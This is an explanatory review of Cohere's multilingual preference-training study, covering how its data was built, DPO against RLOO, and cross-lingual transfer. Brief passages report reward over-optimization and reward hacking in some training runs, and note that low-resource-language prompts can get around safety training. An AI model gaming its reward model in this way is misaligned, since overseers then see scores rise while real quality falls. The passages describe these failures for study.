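# RLHF Can Speak Many Languages: Cohere's study of preference training in 23 languages

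## What problem did the study address, and how did it make its data?

In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) studied how to train a language model on preferences in 23 languages at once. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods that developers use to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant whose answers people like. The six researchers worked at the AI company Cohere and its research lab, Cohere For AI (now Cohere Labs). They released the paper in July 2024 and presented it that November at EMNLP, one of the main conferences on language processing. Most earlier work on such training had dealt with English and a few other well-resourced languages, and it was unclear how much of it would carry over to other languages.

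Developers usually train an assistant in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it then learns to imitate example answers. The last stage, preference optimization, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a verdict on which is better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) followed this sequence at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that labelers had written, collected rankings of model outputs, and trained further on the rankings. Human evaluators preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

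People are slow and expensive judges, so developers often hand the judging to a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. It learns from ranked pairs. Write $r(x, y)$ for its score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and suppose a ranker placed answer $y_c$ above answer $y_r$. The usual loss for that pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

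where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. If the better answer scores 2 points higher, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13. Training pushes the loss down, so better answers come to score higher. The reward model can then rate any number of new answers with no person involved, and its mistakes pass into whatever model trains on its scores.

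### The Okapi puzzle

*Okapi* (Lai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) was the main earlier attempt to take this recipe beyond English. The team started with 158,000 English instructions and answers, most of which they had generated with a language model, and had ChatGPT translate them into 26 languages. For each language, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, either BLOOM or LLaMA, on translated examples. They then sampled several of its answers to each of 42,000 instructions and had ChatGPT rank them. They trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to guide a final round of reinforcement learning. This produced a separate model for every language, and in the team's own tests the full recipe generally beat SFT alone.

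Within months, models with no preference training were scoring higher than Okapi. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Aya 101, a model for 101 languages, and compared it with Okapi and an older multilingual model, mT0. The test was a translated version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam spanning 57 subjects, on which guessing would score 25%. Okapi's best models averaged 28.8%, mT0 reached 31.5%, and Aya 101 reached 37.3%.

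Dang and colleagues set out to explain Okapi's poor results, which might have come from its training method or its translated data. Reinforcement learning on preferences is often unstable even in one language, and training on several can make them interfere with each other. Translated text has an unnatural style, called translationese, and repeatedly translating the same preference pairs gives a model little variety to learn from. Dang and colleagues suspected the data, writing cautiously that the poor results "may be due to" Okapi's reliance on translated preferences.

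The comparison behind the puzzle is weaker evidence than it looks. Okapi's models had 7 billion parameters, while the Aya 101 and mT0 models had 13 billion and were pretrained differently. Okapi was also tested with 25 worked examples in each prompt, and the others with five. More importantly, MMLU mostly measures knowledge, and preference training hardly changes the score. When Dang and colleagues later ran their own preference training, their model's average on MMLU went from 48.2% to 48.5% with one algorithm and to 48.0% with the other. Okapi's low score therefore mostly reflects the model it started from and is weak evidence about whether its preference training worked.

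Okapi's preferences came from ChatGPT's rankings of answers that the target model itself wrote in the target language, so the 2024 paper oversimplifies when it describes them as translated English preferences. Translation still affected the data, though. Lai and colleagues had fine-tuned the target model on translated answers, so its own answers probably already read like translations. They also had ChatGPT translate the answers into English before ranking them, because they considered it a better judge of English. They told it to weigh naturalness, but translation could easily hide clumsy wording in Hindi or Vietnamese. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) still uses the dataset, taking 12,000 samples per language for preference training.

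To test the method on better data, the Cohere team needed a starting model that was good at many languages and had not yet gone through preference optimization. Aya 23 8B met both conditions. *Aya 23* (Aryabumi, Dang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it in May 2024 as an open-weights model with 8 billion parameters, covering 23 languages spoken by about half the world's population. The number of languages was limited because a model of fixed size tends to get worse at each language as it takes on more of them. Rivals such as Gemma 1.1 and Llama 3 had already had preference training, which would have made it harder to measure what a further round added.

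Aya 23 8B's SFT data included 1.63 million answers that Command R+, a larger Cohere model, had written to translated prompts. Many of those prompts came from the same source that the preference study would use. Command R+ would also write one of the two answers in every preference pair, so SFT had already pushed the starting model toward the style that preference training would reward. The SFT data also included 1.1 million translated examples, a likely source of translationese for preference training to remove.

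### Making a preference pair

The team started from about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. To see how the team made Turkish data from one of these prompts, suppose a user asked in English how to keep basil alive on a windowsill.

1. NLLB 3.3B, an open machine translation model, turns the question into Turkish.
2. Command, a Cohere model that is proficient mainly in English, answers the English question. Machine translation then turns its answer into Turkish.
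3. Command R+, which Cohere had trained for multilingual use, takes the Turkish question and answers directly in Turkish.
4. A reward model scores the two Turkish answers. The one with the higher score becomes the "chosen" answer and the other the "rejected" one.

The two answers may give equally good advice about basil, but a translation from English may keep subject pronouns that a Turkish writer would usually leave out, because Turkish verbs already mark the subject. Over thousands of pairs, small differences like this give training a consistent pattern to discourage. The team intended the pairs to steer the model away from translationese in this way.

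Cohere used its own reward model to rank the answers. The preprint by Dang and colleagues identifies it as "Cohere May 2024" and reports a score of 88.2 on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, which put it fourth at the time. The conference version calls it only a closed-source multilingual reward model. Because the model is closed, outsiders cannot rerun the labeling. The team compared its rankings with GPT-4 Turbo's on answers from Command and Command R+, and the two agreed on 87.3% of rankings on average across the 23 languages. Some of that agreement may reflect only a shared preference for Command R+. If two rankers each pick the Command R+ answer 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of pairs even if their choices are otherwise unrelated.

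The reward model ranked the translated answer as the worse one 91% of the time. The authors acknowledge that the ranking is therefore, in most cases, a proxy label for translation. A Turkish pair mostly trains the model to write less like a translation, and carries much less information about which of two fluent answers is more accurate or useful.

The translated answer also came from a different model, so the 91% figure combines the effect of translation with the difference between the two models. Command R+ might have won many of these comparisons even with no translation involved. The paper has no comparison that separates the two effects, such as one between a direct and a translated Turkish answer that both came from Command R+.

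The English pairs contain no translated text. Both models answered the English prompt in English, so the only contrast is between Command's writing and Command R+'s. This matters when comparing a model trained on English pairs with one trained on pairs in several languages, because the second model's training data includes translationese as well as more languages.

### What later work did about translation

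In *CAPO*, Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025) share the worry about translated preferences, arguing that such data often carry over artifacts and biases from the source language and may not reflect what people prefer. They list the Cohere study among those that translate only the prompts, although it also translated Command's answers. They also note that none of the earlier multilingual preference datasets they considered, including Cohere's, was public.

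Their substitute is a purer version of the Cohere contrast. They took sentences that a machine had translated from English and a human had then corrected, and used the corrected version as the chosen answer and the raw one as the rejected answer. In one German pair, the machine had left the English word "turncoat" untranslated and the editor replaced it with "Verräter". Both answers have the same content, so the pair isolates wording, unlike the basil pair. The dataset is narrow, with only 800 training pairs, all of them translation tasks. Some pairs may be useless for training, since one of the two samples in the paper has identical German text on both sides. Standard preference training on these pairs barely raised a Llama model's average on a multilingual conversation test, from 7.03 to 7.09 out of 10. *CAPO*'s method, which changes how much weight each pair gets, reached 7.40.

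Other researchers have continued to translate English preference pairs. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, had gpt-5-chat translate 3,000 of them into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. Both the chosen and the rejected answers are translations, so the model cannot use translationese to distinguish them and has to learn from whatever made one English answer better. Their method, CRPO, ranks four answers in this order: the good answer in the target language, its English original, the bad answer in the target language, and its English original.

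Their baseline, ordinary preference training on the same translated pairs and the English originals, is more informative about the Okapi puzzle. After an adjustment for answer length, a Llama-3-8B model trained this way won about 60% of comparisons against the SFT model in Chinese, 59% in Indonesian and 65% in Korean, but only 46% in Swahili and 35% in Bengali. CRPO raised the Swahili figure to 62% and the Bengali figure to 54%. So translated preferences can help, at least with a strong translator and a language that the base model handles reasonably well. These results fit better with the idea that poor translation, a weak base model or both held Okapi back than with the idea that translation itself did.

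The Cohere study used a different base model, source of answers and ranker from Okapi. It also trained one model on many languages, whereas Okapi had trained one model per language, and it included no run on Okapi-style data. Success would therefore show that preference optimization can work in many languages, which was the more important question, but not which change had made the difference.

Dang and colleagues acknowledge some limits of their data. ShareGPT prompts come disproportionately from the Global North and the West, so the model may absorb a narrow set of cultural viewpoints. The study also ignores dialects and covers only 23 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Any cultural narrowness would be hard to spot in the paper's results, because the creators of its main test set deliberately left out prompts with cultural or geographic references.

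### Four training sets

From the pool of prompts and ranked answers the team made four data mixtures, varying the number of languages and the amount of data.

| Mixture | Languages | Total prompts | Prompts per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-only | English | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Five-language | English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish, Portuguese | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| 23-language | All 23 | 50,000 | about 2,200 |
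| Large 23-language | All 23 | 230,000 | 10,000 |

With the total fixed at 50,000, every added language leaves less data for the others. The large mixture avoids this by giving each of its 23 languages as many prompts as each language gets in the five-language mixture. Those five languages come from several families and include both better- and worse-resourced ones. The other 18 are used to test whether gains spread to languages outside the mixture.

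The team trained Aya 23 8B on each mixture twice, once with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which learns from the stored pairs, and once with RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), which has the model write new answers for the reward model to score. RLOO uses only the prompts from a mixture, so the pairs of direct and translated answers affect only the DPO models. Any training against translationese in the RLOO models must come from the reward model's scores.

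### How to read a win rate

Most of the study's results are win rates. For each test prompt, GPT-4 Turbo receives one answer from the trained model and one from a competitor, in random order, and either picks the better one or declares a tie. The main test set comes from an existing collection, the Aya evaluation suite, and has 200 prompts per language. The prompts are from Dolly, a set of instructions written by people. The non-English versions are machine translations, and professional editors corrected the Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish ones.

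Averaged over all 23 languages, the RLOO model trained on the five-language mixture won 54.4% of comparisons against the original Aya 23 8B, lost 35.8% and tied 9.8%. Its net win rate, wins minus losses, is 18.6 points. The net figure is often more useful than the win rate, because ties can hold a win rate below 50% even for a model that has improved. For instance, the DPO model trained only on English won just 43.3% of its comparisons but lost 40.6%, for a net win rate of 2.7 points.

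Two hundred prompts is a small sample. For a win rate near 50%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% interval for a single language therefore stretches roughly 7 points either way, and a model that scores 53% in Turkish may be no better than one that scores 49%. Net win rates are noisier still. With the proportions of wins and losses above, the standard error for one language is about 6.6 points.

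Averages over 23 languages are steadier. The standard error of an average win rate would fall to about 0.7 points if the languages were independent samples, but they all use the same 200 prompts in translation, and a prompt that suits one model in Czech may well suit it in Polish. The true standard error is therefore between 0.7 and 3.5 points. The net gain of 18.6 points is well outside the noise anywhere in that range, but a gap of one or two points between two mixtures may not be. These calculations also leave out the variation that would appear if the team trained the same model again.

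## Did online training beat offline training?

On all four data mixtures that Dang and colleagues tested, the RLOO model, trained online, scored higher on average than the DPO model, trained offline. But the size of the advantage depends heavily on which runs are compared, and the study's design does not establish whether online training caused it.

DPO and RLOO have the same goal. DPO is called an offline method because it trains on a fixed set of ranked answers, while RLOO is called online because it generates and scores new answers during training.

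### The shared goal

Call the model in training the policy, $\pi$, and write $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. A frozen copy of the starting model, here Aya 23 8B, serves as the reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

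The outer $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts from the training set $D$. The first term inside is the average reward $r(x,y)$ of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. KL is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ over the policy's answers, so it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, a model trained to maximize reward tends to become incoherent.

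### How DPO works

Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), found a way to pursue this goal without reinforcement learning. The derivation, which *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) also sets out, starts from the fact that the best possible policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

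Here $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them toward high-scoring answers. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

so a policy's probabilities imply a reward for every answer. DPO puts this implied reward into the ordinary loss for training a reward model on ranked pairs. The $Z(x)$ term is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels, which leaves

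$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one.

At the start the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.693. Suppose after some training the log-ratio is +0.2 for the chosen answer and −0.4 for the rejected one. The policy now gives the chosen answer 1.22 times its original probability and the rejected answer 0.67 times. With $\beta = 0.5$, the number inside $\sigma$ is $0.5 \times (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3$, and the loss falls to about 0.554.

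The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Values of −1.0 and −1.6 would also give a loss of 0.554, although the policy would then have become less likely to write either answer. The lost probability goes to other answers, and the stored data doesn't show whether those are any good. This is one reason to worry about training on answers that the policy would rarely write itself. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) warns more generally that a mismatch between the model's outputs and the preference data can significantly affect DPO, and suggests running DPO online as a possible remedy.

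### How RLOO works

For each prompt in a mixture, the policy writes $k$ answers, and each receives a reward that already includes the KL penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The method then compares each answer with the average of the others. It estimates the direction in which to change the policy's parameters as

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[R(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(x,y_j)\right]\nabla \log \pi(y_i|x)$$

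The term $\nabla \log \pi(y_i|x)$ is the change in parameters that would most quickly make answer $y_i$ more likely. The bracket, called the advantage, sets the size and sign of that change. Dang and colleagues used $k = 2$. If the two answers have rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, their advantages are +0.8 and −0.8, and the update makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. Rewards of 5.2 and 4.4 would produce the same update, and two equal rewards would produce none.

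With two samples, RLOO resembles DPO quite closely, since each update makes one answer more likely and the other less likely. But in RLOO the policy has just generated both answers, and the update depends on the size of the reward gap, whereas DPO uses only which answer is better.

The usual online method had been PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that most of its machinery is unnecessary for language models. PPO treats every token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate decision and trains an extra model, the critic, to estimate how well an unfinished answer is going. It can need four models in memory at once. Because the reward model scores only complete answers, RLOO treats the whole answer as one decision and compares its reward with those of the other samples instead of using a critic. PPO also clips its updates to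 stop the policy from changing too abruptly. In the team's experiments, clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time and removing it did no harm, presumably because a pretrained model starts out much better than a randomly initialized one.

Ahmadian and colleagues tested the methods in English, using GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with reference answers. On a summarization dataset, RLOO with two samples won 74.2% of comparisons, PPO 67.6% and DPO 66.6%. On a dialogue dataset with a Llama-7B model, RLOO won 62.2%, DPO 61.9% and PPO 32.0%. RLOO clearly beat PPO on both datasets, but it clearly beat DPO only on summarization. Four of the six researchers behind the multilingual study had worked on Ahmadian's paper, which helps explain their choice of algorithm.

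### Settings and results

Both methods trained for two epochs, or passes over the data. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for DPO and ten times higher, $5 \times 10^{-6}$, for RLOO. DPO used $\beta = 0.5$ and RLOO used $\beta = 0.01$. Dang and colleagues say they tried $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 for both methods, but they don't explain how they chose RLOO's 0.01, which is outside that range. DPO's 0.5 is the highest value they list, so a higher one might have worked better.

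With $\beta$ at 0.01, the penalty was only a weak restraint on how far the RLOO runs could move from Aya 23. Under the formula for the best policy, when one answer scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$. That factor is about 7.4 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and more than $10^{43}$ when it is 0.01. Actual training stops far short of this optimum, and the effect also depends on the scale of the closed reward model's scores.

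The next table gives average win rates against the original Aya 23 8B over all 23 languages, with net win rates in brackets.

| Mixture | DPO | RLOO | RLOO's lead in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-only | 43.3% (2.7) | 46.4% (7.5) | 3.1 |
| Five-language | 43.8% (4.7) | 54.4% (18.6) | 10.6 |
| 23-language | 47.0% (9.9) | 54.0% (16.0) | 7.0 |
| Large 23-language | 50.2% (11.2) | 53.4% (16.4) | 3.2 |

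The paper's summary of findings gives RLOO's advantage over DPO as "a maximum 10.6%". That figure is accurate, but it is the largest of four gaps, which average about 6 points, and it comes from the mixture on which DPO gained almost nothing over English-only training. Someone choosing between the methods would probably compare the best run of each, 54.4% for RLOO and 50.2% for DPO, a lead of 4.2 points, or 7.4 in net win rate. On a separate summarization test in 15 languages, the lead was much larger, with 70.7% for the best RLOO run and 56.7% for the best DPO run.

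All of these figures compare the two methods through a third model. The team also had GPT-4 Turbo judge the RLOO and DPO models directly against each other:

| Mixture | English: RLOO wins | English: RLOO loses | 23 languages: RLOO wins | 23 languages: RLOO loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-only | 37.5% | 46.5% | 44.2% | 40.3% |
| Five-language | 50.5% | 40.0% | 51.4% | 38.8% |
| 23-language | 51.0% | 39.5% | 50.4% | 41.3% |
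| Large 23-language | 50.0% | 35.0% | 47.4% | 41.1% |

RLOO beats DPO on average in every row, though by only about 4 points after English-only training. The exception is in English, where the RLOO model trained on English prompts lost to its DPO counterpart by 9 points. That result could easily be chance, because the standard error for a single language is about 6.5 points here. If it is real, it may mean that offline training does well when it has 50,000 pairs in the test language, none containing translated text.

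Two other English results conflict, which is a reason for caution. In English, the DPO model trained on the large mixture had a net win rate of 26.5 points against Aya 23, compared with only 18.0 for the RLOO model. But when the judge compared the two directly, RLOO won by 15 points. Such reversals are unsurprising with only 200 prompts per language. The averages are better evidence, and they all favor RLOO.

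### Why more data did not help RLOO

Going from 50,000 to 230,000 prompts in 23 languages raised DPO's win rate from 47.0% to 50.2%, while RLOO's slipped from 54.0% to 53.4%. It makes sense that DPO would benefit more, because it learns only from the stored pairs, whereas RLOO generates new answers every time it trains on a prompt and so learns more from a small set.

DPO improved less than the win rates suggest, however. Its loss rate also rose, from 37.1% to 39.0%, because the judge declared fewer ties, so its net win rate rose by only 1.3 points. Some of that gain could come from longer training, since two epochs on the large mixture cover 460,000 pairs, counting repeats, compared with 100,000 for the small one.

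In seven of the eight runs, the last version of the model was the best. The exception was RLOO on the large mixture, where quality fell significantly after half an epoch. Dang and colleagues suggest the cause may be reward over-optimization, in which the policy learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates, so scores rise while quality falls. They point out that prompts in low-resource languages can get around the safety training of language models. Developers usually build reward models from language models, so reward models may have similar weaknesses, and training on more languages and prompts creates more chances to expose them.

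The explanation is plausible, particularly with such a weak KL penalty, but the paper doesn't show that reward scores kept rising as quality fell. The amount of training may matter more than the variety of prompts. Half an epoch of the large mixture is 115,000 prompts, and the smaller RLOO runs stopped after 100,000, so they may have ended before the decline would have started. Running one of them for four epochs would have helped to settle this. The 53.4% also comes from a model that had trained for about as long as the others, so it is weak evidence of what RLOO could do with more data if the decline were prevented.

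DPO never queries the reward model during training, so it cannot exploit that model in quite this way, but it may not be immune to over-optimization. The original DPO paper reported a slight drop in performance late in training and raised over-optimization as a possible cause.

### Was it the online training?

Dang and colleagues conclude that their results highlight "the importance of online samples during training". But their offline method, DPO, and their online method, RLOO, differ in more than whether samples were generated during training. Command and Command R+ wrote the answers in the DPO data, while Aya 23 wrote its own answers for RLOO, so DPO's data was off-policy and RLOO's was on-policy. DPO also used fixed judgments of which answer was better, while RLOO received new numerical scores throughout training. Only the DPO data paired translated answers with answers written directly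 in the target language.

One more run would have separated the first two differences. The team could have had Aya 23 write several answers to each prompt before training, ranked them with the same reward model, and trained on the pairs with DPO. If this on-policy DPO model had matched RLOO, the source of the answers would have explained RLOO's advantage, and generating and scoring answers during training would have been unnecessary. Without that run, the study supports only the claim that this RLOO recipe beat this DPO recipe.

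Other research suggests that both factors matter. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) lists eight earlier papers in which on-policy methods, including versions of DPO, significantly outperformed offline training on human feedback. These methods usually refresh both the answers and the verdicts, so the comparisons have much the same confound. Wenbo Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, ran controlled experiments on why repeated rounds of DPO beat a single offline one. A key factor was the explicit preference model that the repeated rounds use to judge answers, and Zhang proposes an offline method designed to share this advantage. That finding applies only partly to the Cohere study, where an explicit reward model had already ranked the offline pairs, although DPO could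 use only the ranking and not the scores.

### What Cohere did next

Cohere's next release combined offline and online training. *Aya Expanse* (Dang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes models with 8 and 32 billion parameters for the same 23 languages. For the SFT stage, several teacher models answered each prompt, and a reward model picked the best answer. The team then reused these answers for a round of offline DPO, with the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

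The team then ran three rounds of online DPO. In each round, the latest model wrote several answers per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the team trained on the resulting pairs. They found that offline training followed by online training worked better than either alone. More than three rounds brought little improvement, required retuning $\beta$, and sometimes led to reward hacking, where the model exploits the reward model's mistakes.

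The offline and online stages together added 7.1 points to the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against Google's Gemma 2 9B, but that figure doesn't show how much each stage contributed. The recipe suggests that RLOO wasn't necessary, since Cohere kept the online sampling but went back to the DPO loss. It also fits with the experiments in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), which indicate that the kind of answers DPO needs changes as alignment proceeds. Answers from stronger models may be useful early on, when the model being trained still writes poor ones, and become less useful later.

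By 2026 Cohere was using preference training much more sparingly, at least for small models. Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026) introduced a 3.35-billion-parameter model covering 70 languages in *Tiny Aya*. Its general-purpose version, Tiny Aya Global, went through what they call a minimal preference tuning phase, which taught the model its name and supported languages while maintaining safety. They kept this phase short to avoid catastrophic forgetting, where new training erases old abilities, and to make the model easier for others to adapt. They don't name an algorithm when describing the recipe, so Tiny Aya isn't evidence for either online or offline training.

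### A closer test

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, came closer to the missing run. They translated 20,000 English prompts into six other European languages and had a model write 64 answers to each prompt in each language. A separate reward model, trained on English preferences but built on a multilingual model, scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one. The rejected one was the answer whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average, which made it clearly worse but usually not the worst. They then used DPO to train the same model offline on these on-policy pairs.

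They did this with EuroLLM-9B and Tiny Aya Global, which they call aya-3B. On open-ended prompts in seven languages, the trained EuroLLM-9B won 53.8% to 58.4% of comparisons against its original version, and the trained aya-3B won 55.5% to 66.3%. These results come from one LLM judge and are adjusted for answer length. With a second judge, EuroLLM-9B still improved, by smaller margins, but aya-3B scored slightly below its original in Danish and English. A model can therefore improve from its own answers without live scoring.

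Zhang and colleagues repeated the EuroLLM-9B training with answers generated by aya-3B to test whether the source of the answers mattered. The table shows how much training on all seven languages together changed the original EuroLLM-9B's scores on a set of structured tests, mostly of knowledge and comprehension.

| Who wrote the answers | Danish | German | English | Spanish | French | Italian | Dutch |
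|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B itself | +1.1 | +1.2 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.8 | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| aya-3B | +1.7 | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 |

They describe this as a sharp contrast and conclude that the gains require on-policy data, but the measured difference is less sharp. EuroLLM-9B's own answers gave better results in five of the seven languages, with an average gain of about 0.4 points, against 0.2 with aya-3B's answers. aya-3B is also a much smaller model, and its answers got lower reward scores in every language, so EuroLLM-9B may have gained less from them because they were worse, not because another model wrote them. In the Cohere study, most of the chosen answers instead came from Command R+, a larger model than Aya 23.

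The same team also compared offline with online DPO, using EuroLLM-9B and the Danish tests. Offline DPO raised the average by about 0.6 points within 200 steps, and the average stayed at that level. Online DPO never moved it more than 0.2 points from the starting level and was much less stable. The team attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy trains on live scores from an external reward model and amplifies that model's biases. Offline training uses the reward model only once.

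This is the opposite of Cohere's result, but it is a weak counterexample. The online run used 16 answers per prompt instead of 64, and covered only one language and one online method. The Danish paper calls the finding "suggestive rather than a general claim". Its seven Danish tests cover skills such as idioms, civic knowledge and reading comprehension. Preference training had barely changed Aya 23's scores on a similar kind of exam, even when the judge clearly preferred its written answers. The feedback loop can't fully explain the result either, because Cohere's reward model was also separate from the policy, and RLOO still produced large gains with it, at least for the first 100,000 prompts.

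## Does preference training in some languages improve others?

Preference training in some languages does improve others, at least among languages the model already knows. Dang and colleagues call a language "unseen" if the prompts used in a run's preference training did not include it. English-only training leaves 22 unseen languages, and five-language training leaves 18. The table shows average results in those languages against the original Aya 23 8B.

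| Mixture | Unseen languages | Method | Wins | Losses | Net win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-only | 22 | DPO | 42.9% | 40.9% | 2.0 |
| English-only | 22 | RLOO | 46.3% | 39.3% | 7.3 |
| Five-language | 18 | DPO | 43.3% | 39.5% | 3.8 |
| Five-language | 18 | RLOO | 54.9% | 35.5% | 19.4 |

Only the last row shows a large gain. DPO's net win rates of 2.0 and 3.8 could easily be noise. The second row contains a small error, since 46.3 minus 39.3 is 7.0, not the net win rate listed. The misprint is probably in the loss rate, which the paper's other averages imply should be about 38.9%.

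Dang and colleagues also report RLOO's largest lead over DPO in unseen languages as 8.3 points in the introduction but 11.6 in the results. The table supports 11.6, the gap between win rates of 54.9% and 43.3%, and no two win rates in it differ by 8.3.

The English-only row includes Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese, but the five-language row doesn't, because those languages are unseen only after English-only training. This difference can't explain RLOO's rise from 7.3 to 19.4. Even if the English-only model's net win rate had been zero in those four languages, it would have averaged only 8.9 in the other 18.

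For RLOO, a language seems to have gained nothing extra from being in the training set. The published averages imply that the five-language model had a net win rate of about 16 points in its own five languages, or about 13 excluding English, compared with 19.4 in the unseen languages. This doesn't show that leaving a language out helps, because the difference is within the noise and Aya 23 may have had more room to improve in some languages than in others.

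DPO's gains spread to other languages much less than RLOO's. After English-only training, the DPO model had a net win rate of 18.5 points in English and 2.0 in the other languages, while the RLOO model had 9.0 and 7.3. One possible reason is that DPO's English pairs compare English text from two different models, so the DPO model may have learned habits of English wording that have no counterpart in Korean or Greek.

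### What "unseen" means

Aya 23 had learned all 23 languages in pretraining and SFT, and the reward model was multilingual too. The five-language model could already write Polish, and preference training in other languages, such as Turkish, changed which kinds of Polish answer it tended to give. The test therefore measures how preferences spread between languages the model already knew. Swahili, which Aya 23 does not cover, would have been a much harder test.

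The gains probably reached languages written in other scripts. All five training languages use the Latin alphabet, as the paper's own language list shows, although Dang and colleagues describe them as having a range of scripts. Ten of the 18 unseen languages use another script, among them Arabic, Greek, Hindi and Korean. The paper breaks results down by language only for the large 23-language runs, where no language is unseen, so we can't tell whether Italian gained more than Korean. Still, the ten are unlikely to have gained nothing. If they had, the other eight would have needed an average net win rate of about 44 points, and no language got above 36 against Aya 23 in the runs with a full breakdown.

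Later evidence is weaker. When Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM-9B on its own answers in seven languages, its scores in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish rose by only 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 points. But these were structured tests on which preference training barely changes scores in any language.

### What happened to English

The next table gives English win rates against Aya 23 8B, with net win rates in brackets.

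| Mixture | English prompts | DPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-only | 50,000 | 52.0% (18.5) | 47.5% (9.0) |
| Five-language | 10,000 | 50.5% (22.0) | 55.5% (25.0) |
| 23-language | about 2,200 | 44.5% (8.0) | 53.0% (16.0) |
| Large 23-language | 10,000 | 57.5% (26.5) | 53.0% (18.0) |

When the training mixture changed from English only to 23 languages, RLOO's win rate rose from 47.5% to 53.0%, while DPO's fell from 52.0% to 44.5%. Dang and colleagues conclude that English can benefit from multilingual training and that DPO is more prone to negative interference between languages.

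The evidence for both conclusions is weak. With 200 prompts, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 5 points, so RLOO's rise of 5.5 points and DPO's fall of 7.5 are about 1.1 and 1.5 standard errors. The true standard error may be somewhat smaller, because all the models answered the same prompts. In net win rate, the changes are +7.0 and −10.5, with a standard error of about 9. A safer conclusion is that RLOO did about as well in English, and perhaps better, when trained on less than a twentieth as many English prompts.

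If DPO's fall is real, interference probably didn't cause it, because DPO got its best English result with the large mixture, which contains the same 23 languages. A shortage of English pairs explains the pattern better. However, the large run also trained for longer, which may have contributed to its result.

### Do more languages bring larger gains?

The paper concludes that the improvement over English-only training "scales" with the number of languages. With the total held at 50,000 prompts, DPO's average win rate over all 23 languages rose with the number of languages, though by only half a point between one language and five. RLOO's leveled off at five languages, but on summarization RLOO kept improving up to 23 languages.

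Every multilingual mixture beat English-only training on average, with both methods. That is good evidence for including some other languages, but weaker evidence about how many. Going from five languages to 23 also turns 18 unseen languages into trained ones, so DPO's rise may come from training on those languages directly rather than from better transfer. With all 23 in the mixture, there are no unseen languages left to measure transfer on, so the unseen-language results only compare English-only training with the five-language mixture.

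The study also tried only one set of five languages and one single-language mixture. A run on 50,000 German or Turkish prompts would have helped to show whether RLOO gained from training on several languages or from training on a language other than English. The DPO results are even harder to interpret because only the non-English pairs contain translated answers.

### Using a reward model in another language

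A related question is whether developers can use a reward model trained in one language to train a policy in another. If so, they would not need to collect human judgments in every language.

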